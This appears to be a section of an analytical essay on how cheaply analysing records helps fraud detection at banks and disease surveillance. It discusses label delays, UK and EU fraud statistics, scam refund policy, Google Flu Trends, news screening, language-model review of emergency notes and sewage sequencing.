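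The system computes features only after that. These are numbers used to compare the payment with the cardholder's past behavior, such as their average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase. Suppose the cardholder usually spends $40 at a time and bought groceries on another continent 50 minutes earlier. A rule written by an expert might give this payment a fraud score of 0.95. A statistical model trained on past payments adds its own estimate, which can draw on combinations of features that no expert has thought of. In the study, this model was a random forest that combined the results of 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

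Investigators phone cardholders about the riskiest payments. If a cardholder knows nothing about the purchase, the investigators label it a fraud, block the card and check its other recent payments. If nobody phones, the label depends on the cardholder, who may notice the charge weeks later and dispute it. If no dispute arrives within a set time, such as a month, the system records the payment as genuine. Some payments recorded as genuine are therefore frauds that the cardholder never noticed.

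A bank that scores a payment before approving it can refuse any payment that scores above a threshold, such as the 1.6 or 13.8 percent calculated earlier from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the threshold for a phone call depends on staffing. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so investigators call about the 100 riskiest cards however many frauds there are.

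### Cheap long before language models

Neural networks have been part of fraud detection since online shopping took off, according to *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019). Payment records suited the computers of the time because every record has the same few fields, mostly numbers and codes, and a bank can compute many of the customer's features in advance. Scoring a new payment then takes only a little arithmetic, while a login like Ms. Ortiz's is much harder to interpret.

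Fraud is also common enough to find. The study covers more than 75 million online card payments from two periods, 2013–14 and 2014–15. In the later period, 0.24 percent of the roughly 185,000 daily payments were fraudulent, or about 1 in 400. By comparison, 1 record in 50,000 came from an intrusion in Axelsson's hypothetical computer network. An investigator who checked 100 random card payments a day would find a fraud about every four days. Of the payments that the best model ranked highest, 77 percent were fraudulent. The share of cards with fraud was lower, at 37 of every 100 checked, because the top payments often included several frauds on the same card.

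The number of investigators limits how much fraud the bank catches even when scoring is cheap, as the economists' argument predicts. When the researchers let investigators check 300 cards a day instead of 100, the best model's detection score on the 2013–14 data rose from 40 to 48 percent of the maximum possible.

### Labels that arrive late

Fraudsters usually have time to use a card more than once. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system in which the bank blocked only 1 percent of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day. Blocking most of the rest took up to ten days. More than 90 percent of the accounts had at least one further payment within a day. Those later payments can help a model recognize the first fraud, though some of the money is gone by then.

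The delay also affects what a model can learn. Customers change their habits, for instance during holidays, and fraudsters change their methods. This drift makes a model trained on old records less accurate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured the effect by training the same type of model on different sets of labels. The table shows the share of checked cards that had fraud on them, assuming ordinary labels take 15 days to arrive.

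| Labels the model learned from | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Every label at once, with no delay (impossible in practice) | 27% | 31% |
| Labels at least 15 days old, with daily updates | 24% | 24% |
| One early batch of labels, with no updates | 20% | 23% |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 35% | 36% |
| Verdicts and older labels mixed together | 25% | 25% |
| Verdicts and older labels in separate models, then averaged | 38% | 38% |

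In 2014–15, the 15-day delay reduced performance by 7 percentage points, and never updating the model reduced it by only 1 more. Most of the benefit of updating therefore came from the newest labels. This may be because fraud comes in short waves that end before the disputes arrive, but the study did not test that explanation.

Investigators' verdicts were more useful than immediate labels on every payment. They cover few payments, but those are the suspicious ones, where telling fraud from legitimate payments matters most. Mixing the verdicts with the older labels removed most of the benefit, because well over 100,000 ordinary payments a day swamped the verdicts. Having a team that phones customers every day therefore helps most, and a large archive is a smaller advantage than it seems, as with the sales forecasts discussed earlier.

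The drawback of the investigators' verdicts is that they cover only cards the model selected for checking. The model trained only on verdicts was the worst of those tested at ranking all payments, because its training data included so few ordinary ones. A standard correction gives less weight to the kinds of payment most likely to have been selected. With a seven-day delay, it lowered the share of checked cards that had fraud from 32 to 26 percent in 2014–15, because those kinds of payment were also the most likely to be frauds.

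*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that some drift can't be detected until the labels arrive. If fraudsters stop buying televisions and start buying groceries in ordinary amounts, the overall mix of payments hardly changes, so the bank can't see the new method in the incoming records and has to wait for customers to complain. The fraudsters find out within seconds whether a payment went through, so they get feedback much faster than the bank even if both have equally good software.

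A bank can try to estimate how much its model's performance has declined without waiting for labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses one such method, which researchers tested on Mastercard's private data. They found that the estimate is feasible only month by month, which is too slow for decisions a bank has to make daily or weekly.

### Labels that never arrive

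When a bank refuses a payment, no money moves and the customer has nothing to dispute, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay. Late labels only make the bank's estimate of the model's accuracy out of date, provided the delay has nothing to do with the model's decision or the true label. The estimate becomes biased when the model's own refusals determine which labels are missing.

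One remedy is to check a random sample. Suppose a bank would normally refuse 10,000 payments a day, averaging $100 each. It approves a random 100 of them, and 30 turn out to be frauds. The bank can infer that about 3,000 of the 10,000 are frauds and about 7,000 come from honest customers. The test costs it $3,000 a day in stolen money. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered asking investigators to check informative but less suspicious payments, but judged it unrealistic because every such check would leave a riskier card unchecked.

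The missing labels also make the industry's own figures for prevented fraud less certain. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, says that members prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Banks can confirm some attempts by phoning the customer, but any legitimate payment that they refuse and count as prevented fraud inflates the figure.

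### Card fraud and scams since 2016

Losses are easier to count than prevented fraud. UK Finance separates unauthorized fraud, where someone other than the account holder makes the payment, from "authorized push payment" scams, where a criminal tricks the account holder into sending a bank transfer. Comparable figures for authorized scams begin in 2020.

| Year | Card fraud losses | Card fraud cases | Card losses per £100 spent | Authorized scam losses | Authorized scam cases |
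|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £618m | 1.82m | 8.4p | – | – |
| 2020 | £574m | 2.84m | 7.6p | £421m | 155,000 |
| 2021 | £525m | 2.82m | 6.3p | £583m | 196,000 |
| 2022 | £556m | 2.73m | 6.0p | £485m | 207,000 |
| 2023 | £551m | 2.69m | 5.8p | £460m | 232,000 |
| 2024 | £593m | 3.41m | 6.0p | £484m | 231,000 |
| 2025 | £595m | 3.78m | 5.7p | £576m | 248,000 |

The number of card fraud cases doubled between 2016 and 2025, while the average loss per case fell from about £340 to £158. These figures could mean that banks are blocking cards after one small purchase gets through, or that thieves are keeping purchases small to avoid detection.

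It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reading records. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million to £4.7 million as more countries adopted cards with chips, which are harder to copy. Online shoppers also have to confirm more purchases with a one-time passcode. UK Finance credits these codes with lowering the average loss, although criminals now trick customers into revealing them.

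The European figures also suggest that such checks matter. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), found that the fraud rate on card payments was about 17 times higher for recipients outside the European Economic Area than for those in the cardholder's own country. European law requires strong authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, but merchants elsewhere may not use it. Cross-border payments may also be riskier for other reasons, so authentication may not explain the whole difference.

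Total payment fraud in the area rose by 17 percent to €4.2 billion in 2024. Card fraud grew by 4 percent, to €1.3 billion, while fraudulent bank transfers grew by 24 percent, to €2.5 billion. Fraud stayed at about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments. In the United States, consumers reported losing about $12.5 billion to many kinds of fraud in 2024, up from about $10 billion in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission. These totals exclude losses that victims did not report.

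### Did fraud fall or move?

Total losses in Britain, including fraud through online banking and checks, rose from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025. Prices rose by more than a quarter over that period, so losses fell in real terms, which means banks did not simply shift the same amount of fraud from one type to another. But the mix has changed. In 2025, unauthorized losses fell by 5 percent and authorized losses rose by 19 percent. In Europe, scams that tricked the payer accounted for 74 percent of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65 percent a year earlier.

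These trends don't prove that the same criminals switched methods. Stolen passcodes are better evidence, because they show thieves targeting customers when they could not get past a technical check.

In the bank's records, an authorized scam may look like any other payment. The customer uses her own phone and password and confirms the payment when the bank asks. Lohn's mathematical limit applies, so the bank needs another source of information rather than a better model.

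Banks have found such a source for scams in which the victim means to pay a real company or person, such as a solicitor handling a house purchase, but a criminal supplies different account details. Banks can now check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. These scams fell from over half of authorized losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

Checking the payee's name doesn't help when the victim knows who they are paying and the payee is dishonest. These scams include fake investments, goods that never arrive and false romances. They cost British victims £437 million in 2025, up 35 percent in a year, including £221.5 million lost to investment scams. Many begin with small payments that would not look unusual, so the bank's records show an established payee by the time the large payments come. Victims who believe in an investment also tend to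 ignore warnings.

Someone other than the bank usually holds the evidence of the deception. UK Finance reports that 66 percent of authorized scams begin online and 17 percent through phone calls or texts. A social media company may have the false advertisement and the messages, while the bank has only a record of the payment. In one trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform, which then detected 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements. Some mobile networks also send banks live warnings about possible scams. UK Finance gives no false alarm rate for either project, and it has an interest in showing that other industries should do more.

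### What AI-made deception has added

Everyone in the field seems to agree that AI is making scams worse, but nobody has measured by how much. The consumer group Which? (2026) says that advances in AI have made scams more sophisticated than ever. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection and so have a commercial interest in the threat, describe criminals using AI to impersonate people convincingly and to fake video when opening accounts. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show a 62 percent rise in attempted scams in 2025, but the companies do not say how many of those attempts involved AI.

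The official loss figures can't settle the question either. None of the British or European series counts AI-made scams separately, and a victim may not know whether a person or a program wrote the messages. The figures also lag, because investment scams take up to 18 months on average to be reported, according to data from Refundee, a firm that represents victims. Many of the losses that banks recorded in 2025 therefore came from scams that began in 2023 or 2024, when criminals had much weaker models.

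This pattern of growth is what we would expect if deception had become cheaper. A romance or investment scam takes weeks of conversation, which used to require paid or coerced workers but which a language model can now produce for almost nothing. In BioCatch's data, malware and remote control of victims' computers declined while manipulation of victims increased. But banks were also worst at stopping scams with a dishonest payee, so those scams might have grown without AI.

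### Pooling the records of many banks

Money launderers move stolen funds through accounts at several banks, so that each bank sees only part of the trail. The operator of the payment system that connects the banks sees every transfer between them, though it knows much less about each customer. The operator might therefore find patterns that no single bank could.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has tested the idea. In 2023, its Project Aurora used AI to detect cross-border money laundering, with techniques that protect customers' privacy, according to FStech's *Bank of England trials AI to detect fraud in real-time payments*. A later project with the Bank of England, Hertha, measured what a domestic payment system could add to banks' own monitoring. The results are in the BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time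 retail payment systems*.

No real data set had the necessary labels, so the project team created an artificial one with 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks and 308 million payments over a year. The team added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, such as collecting money from many accounts into one. About 1 percent of accounts and 0.04 percent of payments were criminal. The team trained models on seven of the types using the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months. It left the other three types out of the training data to see how well the models would detect new methods. Each model flagged the 1 percent of accounts it scored as riskiest.

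| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system alone did worse than the banks, even though it had data on the whole network. The banks had data on their customers' income, cash deposits and other payments, which was slightly more useful. Combining the two found 12 percent more criminal accounts overall and about a quarter more for new types of scheme. Banks did best when they used past investigations to learn when to trust the payment system's score. Taking the higher of the two scores worked less well.

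A 49 percent hit rate still puts many honest people under suspicion. Since the models flagged 1 percent of accounts and about 1 percent were criminal, roughly half of the flagged accounts were innocent. A country with 10 million accounts would have about 51,000 innocent accounts flagged. The operator can reduce this number by flagging fewer accounts. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest, 95 percent of them were criminal, but it missed most of the other criminal accounts.

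Labels mattered more than pooling. Models trained on labeled cases found 39 percent of the criminal accounts, while models that looked for unusual accounts without any past examples found only 6 percent. Even for the new types of scheme, training on labeled cases of other schemes raised the share found from 5 percent to 31 percent.

These results probably overstate what a real system would achieve. The team created the criminal accounts, so it could label all of them, whereas a real bank can label only the launderers it has caught. The simulated criminals also did not respond to being detected. If pooling exposed chains of transfers between domestic banks, real launderers could use more cash or send money abroad, where a domestic payment system would record less of their activity.

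### Most transactions unmonitored

The benefit of pooling records also depends on each bank analyzing its own. In October 2024, TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to breaking the law on money-laundering controls and to conspiring to launder money. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring left out 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The monitoring excluded all domestic transfers through the main American clearing system and most checks.

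TD Bank had the records and the software, and regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. But executives insisted that budgets stay flat, and the bank added no new detection scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them deposited huge amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Staff could see this happening at the counter, so the bank hardly needed better analysis to catch that network.

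Running a basic detector on the unmonitored transactions would have cost TD Bank little compared with the roughly $3 billion it agreed to pay in penalties. Investigating the alerts and turning away profitable customers would have been the expensive part. Banks often have to refund customers for card fraud they miss, but they may earn fees on laundered money until a regulator steps in. The case is therefore evidence against the fifth premise, that the holder is willing to act, in a business where analyzing records had been cheap for decades.

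### Making banks pay for scams

Victims of authorized scams have also traditionally borne most of the loss. In Europe in 2024, customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent transfers, compared with 38 percent for card fraud. In October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator tried to change banks' incentives by requiring them to refund most victims of domestic transfer scams. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half of the refund.

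The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The rule excludes international transfers and cryptocurrency, and a bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly careless or took part in the fraud.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, examined the first year. Many banks had already joined a voluntary refund scheme, and its members returned 68 percent of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17 percent at other firms. The bigger change was for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing. They hold the records of "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money, but had little financial reason to search those records.

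Once firms were liable, many introduced new monitoring of incoming payments, held suspicious transfers and hired specialist staff. One firm outside the voluntary scheme said its chief executive ordered a review of its scam controls because of the new costs, and it then built new machine-learning models. A member of the voluntary scheme said that without the rule it "wouldn't have been introducing major change on the mule side" at that time. The technology was available before October 2024, so the rule seems to have changed how much banks wanted to use it.

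Frontier Economics estimates that monthly scam losses were 21 percent lower after the rule than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. The firms with the most to lose improved most, as one would expect if the rule worked, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

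UK Finance's 19 percent rise in authorized losses for 2025 is not directly comparable with Frontier Economics' 21 percent fall because the two organizations date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and Frontier Economics when the victim sends the money. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics included only scams that victims reported within six months. That excludes many investment scams, which are the largest category by value and take the longest to come to light. The 21 percent fall is therefore best read as a fall in scams that victims notice quickly. Delayed labels make fraud policy harder to evaluate, in addition to the problems they cause for fraud models.

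Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. After several stable years, losses from international scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the regulator settled the rule. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed that criminals were at least partly switching to other payment methods.

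The evaluation estimates that prevention and administration cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. If the slower scams fell in proportion, the rule would save a further £18 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, its savings would be £39 million lower. With both adjustments, the result is between a net loss of £4 million and a net gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because scams would otherwise have grown, partly through AI, but it could not estimate by how much.

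The benefit to victims is clearer. Banks refunded 65 percent of all scam losses, up from 54 percent. The regulator reports 88 percent over the first 18 months (PSR, 2026), but that figure counts only claims that banks accepted as eligible. Refunds do not seem to have made people careless. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims for lack of caution, and only 24 percent of consumers in an early survey knew the rule existed.

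The banks now argue that online platforms and phone companies should share the cost, since most scams begin there. The banks would benefit, but the British experience gives their argument some support, because receiving banks searched their records for mules much harder once they had to pay for missing them. Platforms hold advertisements and messages that banks can't see, and the refund rule gives platforms no similar reason to search them. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rule for December 2026.

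## Disease surveillance: records that exist only if someone tests

A bank's systems record every card payment, including fraudulent ones, but an infection leaves no record unless someone examines the patient or tests a sample.

Disease also differs from fraud because it has no intelligent opponent. A virus can't study a health agency's methods or buy access to a language model, so the fourth premise, that the other side gains less from cheap analysis, holds almost automatically in a natural outbreak. Cheap analysis alone may not put health agencies ahead even here, where their advantage should be clearest, because they have no record of most infections and are often slow to act on the ones they know about.

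### From infection to report

The first table included a sample record for specimen 7718, in which a laboratory detected *Salmonella*. That record exists only because the patient felt ill enough to see a doctor, the doctor ordered a test, the test worked and the laboratory reported the result. The table below follows 1,000 infections through the same steps, using invented rates.

| Step | Share that reach it from the step before | Cases left |
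|---|---|---|
| Infection | – | 1,000 |
| Symptoms | 60% | 600 |
| Visit to a doctor | 30% | 180 |
| Test ordered | 25% | 45 |
| Pathogen found | 90% | about 40 |
| Result reported | 95% | about 38 |

The health agency learns of about 4 percent of the infections, and even an AI that read its reports perfectly could not find the rest. An AI that read the doctors' notes could raise the number of reports to about 154 if it persuaded the doctors to test all 180 patients. But the gain would come from 135 extra tests, which somebody has to pay for.

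Epidemiologists distinguish under-ascertainment from under-reporting. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* defines under-ascertainment as the loss of people who have symptoms but never contact a health service. Under-reporting is the loss of people who seek care but are misdiagnosed or never reported. To estimate the true number of cases, researchers divide the number of reported cases by the probability of passing each step, as *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* does. In the invented example, each report stands for about 16 people with symptoms, or 26 infections.

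The number of actual cases per reported case varies a great deal between countries. For salmonella, *Estimation of the Expected Change in Domestic Human Salmonella Cases in Sweden* uses 6.7 for Sweden and 16.6 for the Netherlands. The Dutch figure is rough because it is one expert's estimate. If both are right, the same number of reports would mean about 2.5 times as many cases in the Netherlands as in Sweden.

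An agency can still follow an outbreak if it misses the same share of cases every week, because its reports rise and fall with the true number. The reports become a less reliable guide when that share changes, for example because a frightening news story sends more people to the doctor.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google tried to bypass most of these steps by counting searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly figures from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers on the share of visits for flu-like illness. It publishes them six days after the week ends and revises them for weeks afterward. Google had its search records immediately. Its engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 of the CDC's data points, and built Google Flu Trends on 45 of those terms.

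With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by accident. The engineers had to throw out searches about high school basketball, which are common in flu season. The finished model still partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in the spring.

Google revised the model, which had been estimating too low, and it then estimated too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. It overshot by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. It also put that winter's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. The model's average error was 0.49 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's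 older figures and 0.23 for a combination of the two.

Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than news coverage of a bad flu season. The coverage probably led some healthy people to search for symptoms, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for words like "fever" and "cough." Google had a vast number of records, but they only showed what people typed, so both changes could have produced more flu searches without any more flu. Criminals cause much of the drift in fraud detection, but here the record holder seems to have caused it by improving its own product.

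Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged Google's flu estimates too harshly. Earlier studies had compared the estimates with the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. Google's estimates were still less accurate than the CDC's preliminary figures for the same week. Their average squared error was 33 times as large in the 2012–13 season and 2.5 times as large in the other seasons. But correcting Google's estimates each week with recent CDC data reduced their error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's preliminary figures and available sooner.

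The searches contained useful information, but extracting it required a smaller set of records from doctors, which arrived more slowly. Those records served the same purpose as labels in fraud detection. Google shut the service down in 2015.

### Screening the news

Health agencies also search the news for outbreaks abroad. Many use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the European Commission. It gathers news reports, social media posts and material from official websites, and sorts them by disease, place and language.

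*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how South Korea's disease agency used EIOS from June to October 2023. The system collected 99,945 items. Eight trained staff picked out 2,844 that might matter, checked them, and judged 425 to be possible threats to the country. The other 85 percent or so were false alarms.

The agency spotted eight outbreaks, including diphtheria in Guinea and Nipah virus in India, before WHO posted them on its sites. It was ahead by 5 to 41 days, with an average of 20. But WHO may know about an outbreak for some time before posting it, so the agency's lead over WHO itself was probably shorter. A news report also usually means somebody nearby has already noticed the illness. The agency learned of seven other outbreaks from WHO's restricted site for governments, and WHO posted another five that the agency did not class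 as threats.

In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agency gains by screening more news sources. For two weeks in July 2023, a duty officer at Germany's public health institute screened 56 sources as usual, while an evaluator screened more than 1,000.

| | 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
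| Signals found by the day of screening, of the 20 the team reported | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The larger set contained one more signal, though with only 20 signals that difference could easily be chance. It also typically had the news half a day earlier. The test probably overstates how much both sets caught, because it counts only outbreaks that the team reported. At an assumed price of one cent per article, a language model could read the additional 34,408 articles for about $344. That would solve the workload problem, but the agency would gain very little, and a model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the larger set would also raise about 355 false alarms.

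The German team may have missed more because it didn't maintain its sources than because its reading was limited. When the researchers checked the 56 sources in December, only 35 were still supplying articles.

Both evaluations predate EIOS 2.0, which uses AI to analyze reports and which more than 110 countries now use, according to *Public health round-up*. Better AI should help with false alarms and foreign languages. Kim and colleagues found few events in parts of Africa and East Asia, and they think language may be one reason. They think a lack of laboratories there may be another, and AI can't find a report of a disease that nobody has diagnosed.

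### Reading emergency-room notes

Hospital notes describe patients more directly than news reports do, but people rarely have time to search them. Kotz (2025), in *Generative AI Uncovers Undetected Bird Flu Exposure Risks in Maryland Emergency Departments*, describes a University of Maryland study in which GPT-4 Turbo searched the notes from 13,494 emergency visits in 2024 for mentions of risky contact with animals, such as a job on a poultry farm. All the patients were adults with a respiratory illness or an eye infection, which can be early signs of H5N1 bird flu.

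The search flagged 76 visits. Staff reviewed them in 26 minutes and confirmed that 14 patients had recently been in contact with animals known to carry the virus. At 3 cents a note, the search cost about $400. This case fits the argument that cheap analysis favors the record holder. The hospitals already had the information, usually because a doctor had noted the patient's occupation in passing, but the cost of reading the notes had kept anyone from looking for it.

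None of the 14 patients had been tested specifically for H5N1, so nobody knows whether any of them was infected, and by the time of the study it was too late to find out. The researchers hope to run the model while patients are still in the hospital, when it could prompt a doctor to order the test.

In an earlier trial on 10,000 visits, 90 percent of the notes that the model flagged did mention an animal, counting any animal, including dogs. About 2 percent of the notes it passed over also mentioned one. At that rate, the model would have missed about 270 mentions among the 2024 visits, though many of those would be pets. For contact that matters for bird flu, precision was 14 in 76, or 18 percent, which is still manageable when a review takes 20 seconds. The model also could not find contact with animals if nobody had asked the patient about it, because the note would not mention it.

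### Making the record from sewage

Sewage contains material from everyone on the sewer line, whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor, so testing it avoids most of the losses in the chain. But someone has to analyze the water to create the record, and that can cost far more than interpreting the result.

PCR, the cheaper method, detects a chosen stretch of genetic material, so it finds only the pathogens that someone has decided to look for. The alternative is untargeted, or metagenomic, sequencing. A machine reads a random sample of the genetic fragments in the water, and software compares them with known genomes. This can reveal a virus that nobody expected, but most of the fragments come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer. Roughly 1 fragment in 10,000 comes from a human virus, according to *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026), and a virus that has just begun to spread would supply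 a tiny part of that.

Suppose a new pathogen makes up 1 in 100 million of the genetic fragments in a sample. A laboratory that sequences a billion fragments will get 10 matches on average. If it sequences only 100 million, it will get one on average, but there is a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) that it gets none, and then no software can find the pathogen in the data.

In April 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research group that looks for new pathogens in sewage, put the price of sequencing a billion fragments at less than $1,000, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. Ten matches would therefore cost less than $1,000. If the laboratory wanted 100 matches before raising an alarm, it would have to sequence 10 billion fragments, which would cost less than $10,000 per sample.

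The same share of viral fragments in sewage can correspond to very different infection rates. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared sequencing data from earlier studies with local infection rates in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. When 1 percent of people caught the COVID-19 virus in a week, the virus's share of the sequenced fragments ranged from about 1 in 2.6 billion in one study to 1 in 4 million in another. A share of 1 in 100 million could therefore mean that 1 person in 2,400 caught the virus that week, or that a quarter of the city did. The researchers suspect that differences in sewers and laboratory methods explain the variation.

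They also estimated what it would cost per year to monitor one site, with weekly samples and an alarm after 100 matches.

| Virus and method | Alarm by the time 1% of people have been infected | Alarm by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
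| Like the COVID-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

If infections double every five days, they take about 33 days to grow from 0.01 to 1 percent of the population. In the cheapest untargeted case for a virus like COVID-19, getting a warning a month earlier costs about $1.8 million a year per site.

Enrichment uses chemical probes to pick out a chosen list of viruses, about 40 in this case, before sequencing. It makes early warning affordable, but only for viruses on the list, so it might miss a new one.

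Choosing a better sample can also reduce the cost. McLaren's team found that human viruses were typically about 13 times more concentrated in wastewater from airplanes than in Boston's sewage. When 1 in 1,000 people has the COVID-19 virus, sequencing enough to detect it would cost about $1,000 with city sewage and about $75 with airplane waste. These results cover four days at one airport. An airplane sample also contains waste from far fewer people, so it may miss a rare infection.

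Cheap AI does help review the results. SecureBio (2026), the organization that runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory under a new name, reports that its software began flagging so many fragments that they threatened to overwhelm its experts. AI models now check the fragments first and handle the clear cases, while people still review the rest. This has cut the experts' work by about 80 percent.

Searching for unknown pathogens is harder. The group searched 84 billion pairs of fragments from one city for any sequence that was growing exponentially, without comparing it to known genomes. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that so many short sequences were growing that the method could not yet handle them all. This is the base-rate problem again, since most things that multiply in a sewer are harmless.

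SecureBio's American sewage network has detected measles 21 times, including a single case in an area of more than a million people. The group doesn't know how many cases it missed. Its fastest warning came seven days after someone took the sample. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every five days would grow by a factor of 2.6.

### Pathogens that escape the test

If a test leads to treatment, a strain that the test misses will spread further than the others. Natural selection can therefore have much the same effect as planning, even though a pathogen can't plan.

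Rapid tests for the deadliest form of malaria usually look for a protein called HRP2. Some parasites have lost the *hrp2* gene and don't make the protein, so an infected patient can test negative and go home without treatment. Researchers reported such parasites in Peru in 2010, and by 2016 they were common enough in Eritrea that the country changed its tests. WHO advises countries to switch once missing genes cause the test to miss more than 5 percent of infections. Testing can help these parasites spread because the infections it misses go untreated, but this doesn't fully explain why they are common, since they were already common in parts of Peru where clinics relied on microscopes.

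Sweden had a clearer case in 2006. A county laboratory noticed an unexpected fall in chlamydia infections and discovered a variant that lacked the stretch of DNA that two companies' tests looked for. The variant made up a much larger share of infections in counties that used those tests than in counties that used a third company's test. Many infected people had been getting negative results and no treatment, which made chlamydia appear to decline in the official figures.

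A variant that the test misses can become more common with only a small advantage. Suppose the variant starts as 1 percent of infections, and each infection the test misses leads to 20 percent more new infections than one the test catches. The variant then makes up 6 percent of infections after 10 rounds of transmission and 28 percent after 20.

More analysis of the negative results would not have identified the infected patients, because their results looked the same as those of uninfected patients. Comparing counties that used different tests could have raised suspicion, and AI could make such comparisons cheaply for every disease and brand of test. Confirming the suspicion would still require a different test. Genetic changes are less likely to hide a pathogen from untargeted sequencing, which doesn't depend on any single stretch of DNA.

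### From warning to action

A test can also miss a pathogen because it was designed for another one. On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak that had probably begun in February (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). Health workers attributed some early cases to malaria or typhoid, and laboratories at first tested for the more common type of Ebola, not the rare Bundibugyo virus that was spreading. By August 10, the government had confirmed 4,200 cases, including more than 1,900 deaths.

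If the clinics kept notes that an AI could read, it might have detected that patients were not recovering as malaria patients should. It could not have solved the problems that came next, when some health workers went on strike over unpaid wages, teams ran short of protective gear, and rebel groups threatened them.

In two other outbreaks, the response lagged so far behind the first warnings that faster reading could have saved at most a few days. Guinea reported Ebola to WHO in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, and more than 11,000 people eventually died. On December 31, 2019, WHO picked up reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, partly through EIOS. It declared an emergency 30 days later, and many governments took few precautions until March. Cases that double every five days increase 64-fold in 30 days.

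Routine warnings may lead to even less action. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues asked the six German officers whether the signals they found through EIOS led to public health action. Two agreed, two disagreed and two were neutral. Their answers differed partly because some of them counted sending a report as action. The team reported 223 signals over six months, and 27 of them came up at the weekly conference with state health authorities.

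The Center for Health Security (2026), a research center at Johns Hopkins University, expects the same difficulty with sequencing. In its example, an unfamiliar flu-like sequence turns up in the sewage of three large cities, and officials have to decide whether to warn hospitals or the public before they know if anyone is ill. The center warns that such a system could become "an expensive data generator" without decision rules and trained staff.

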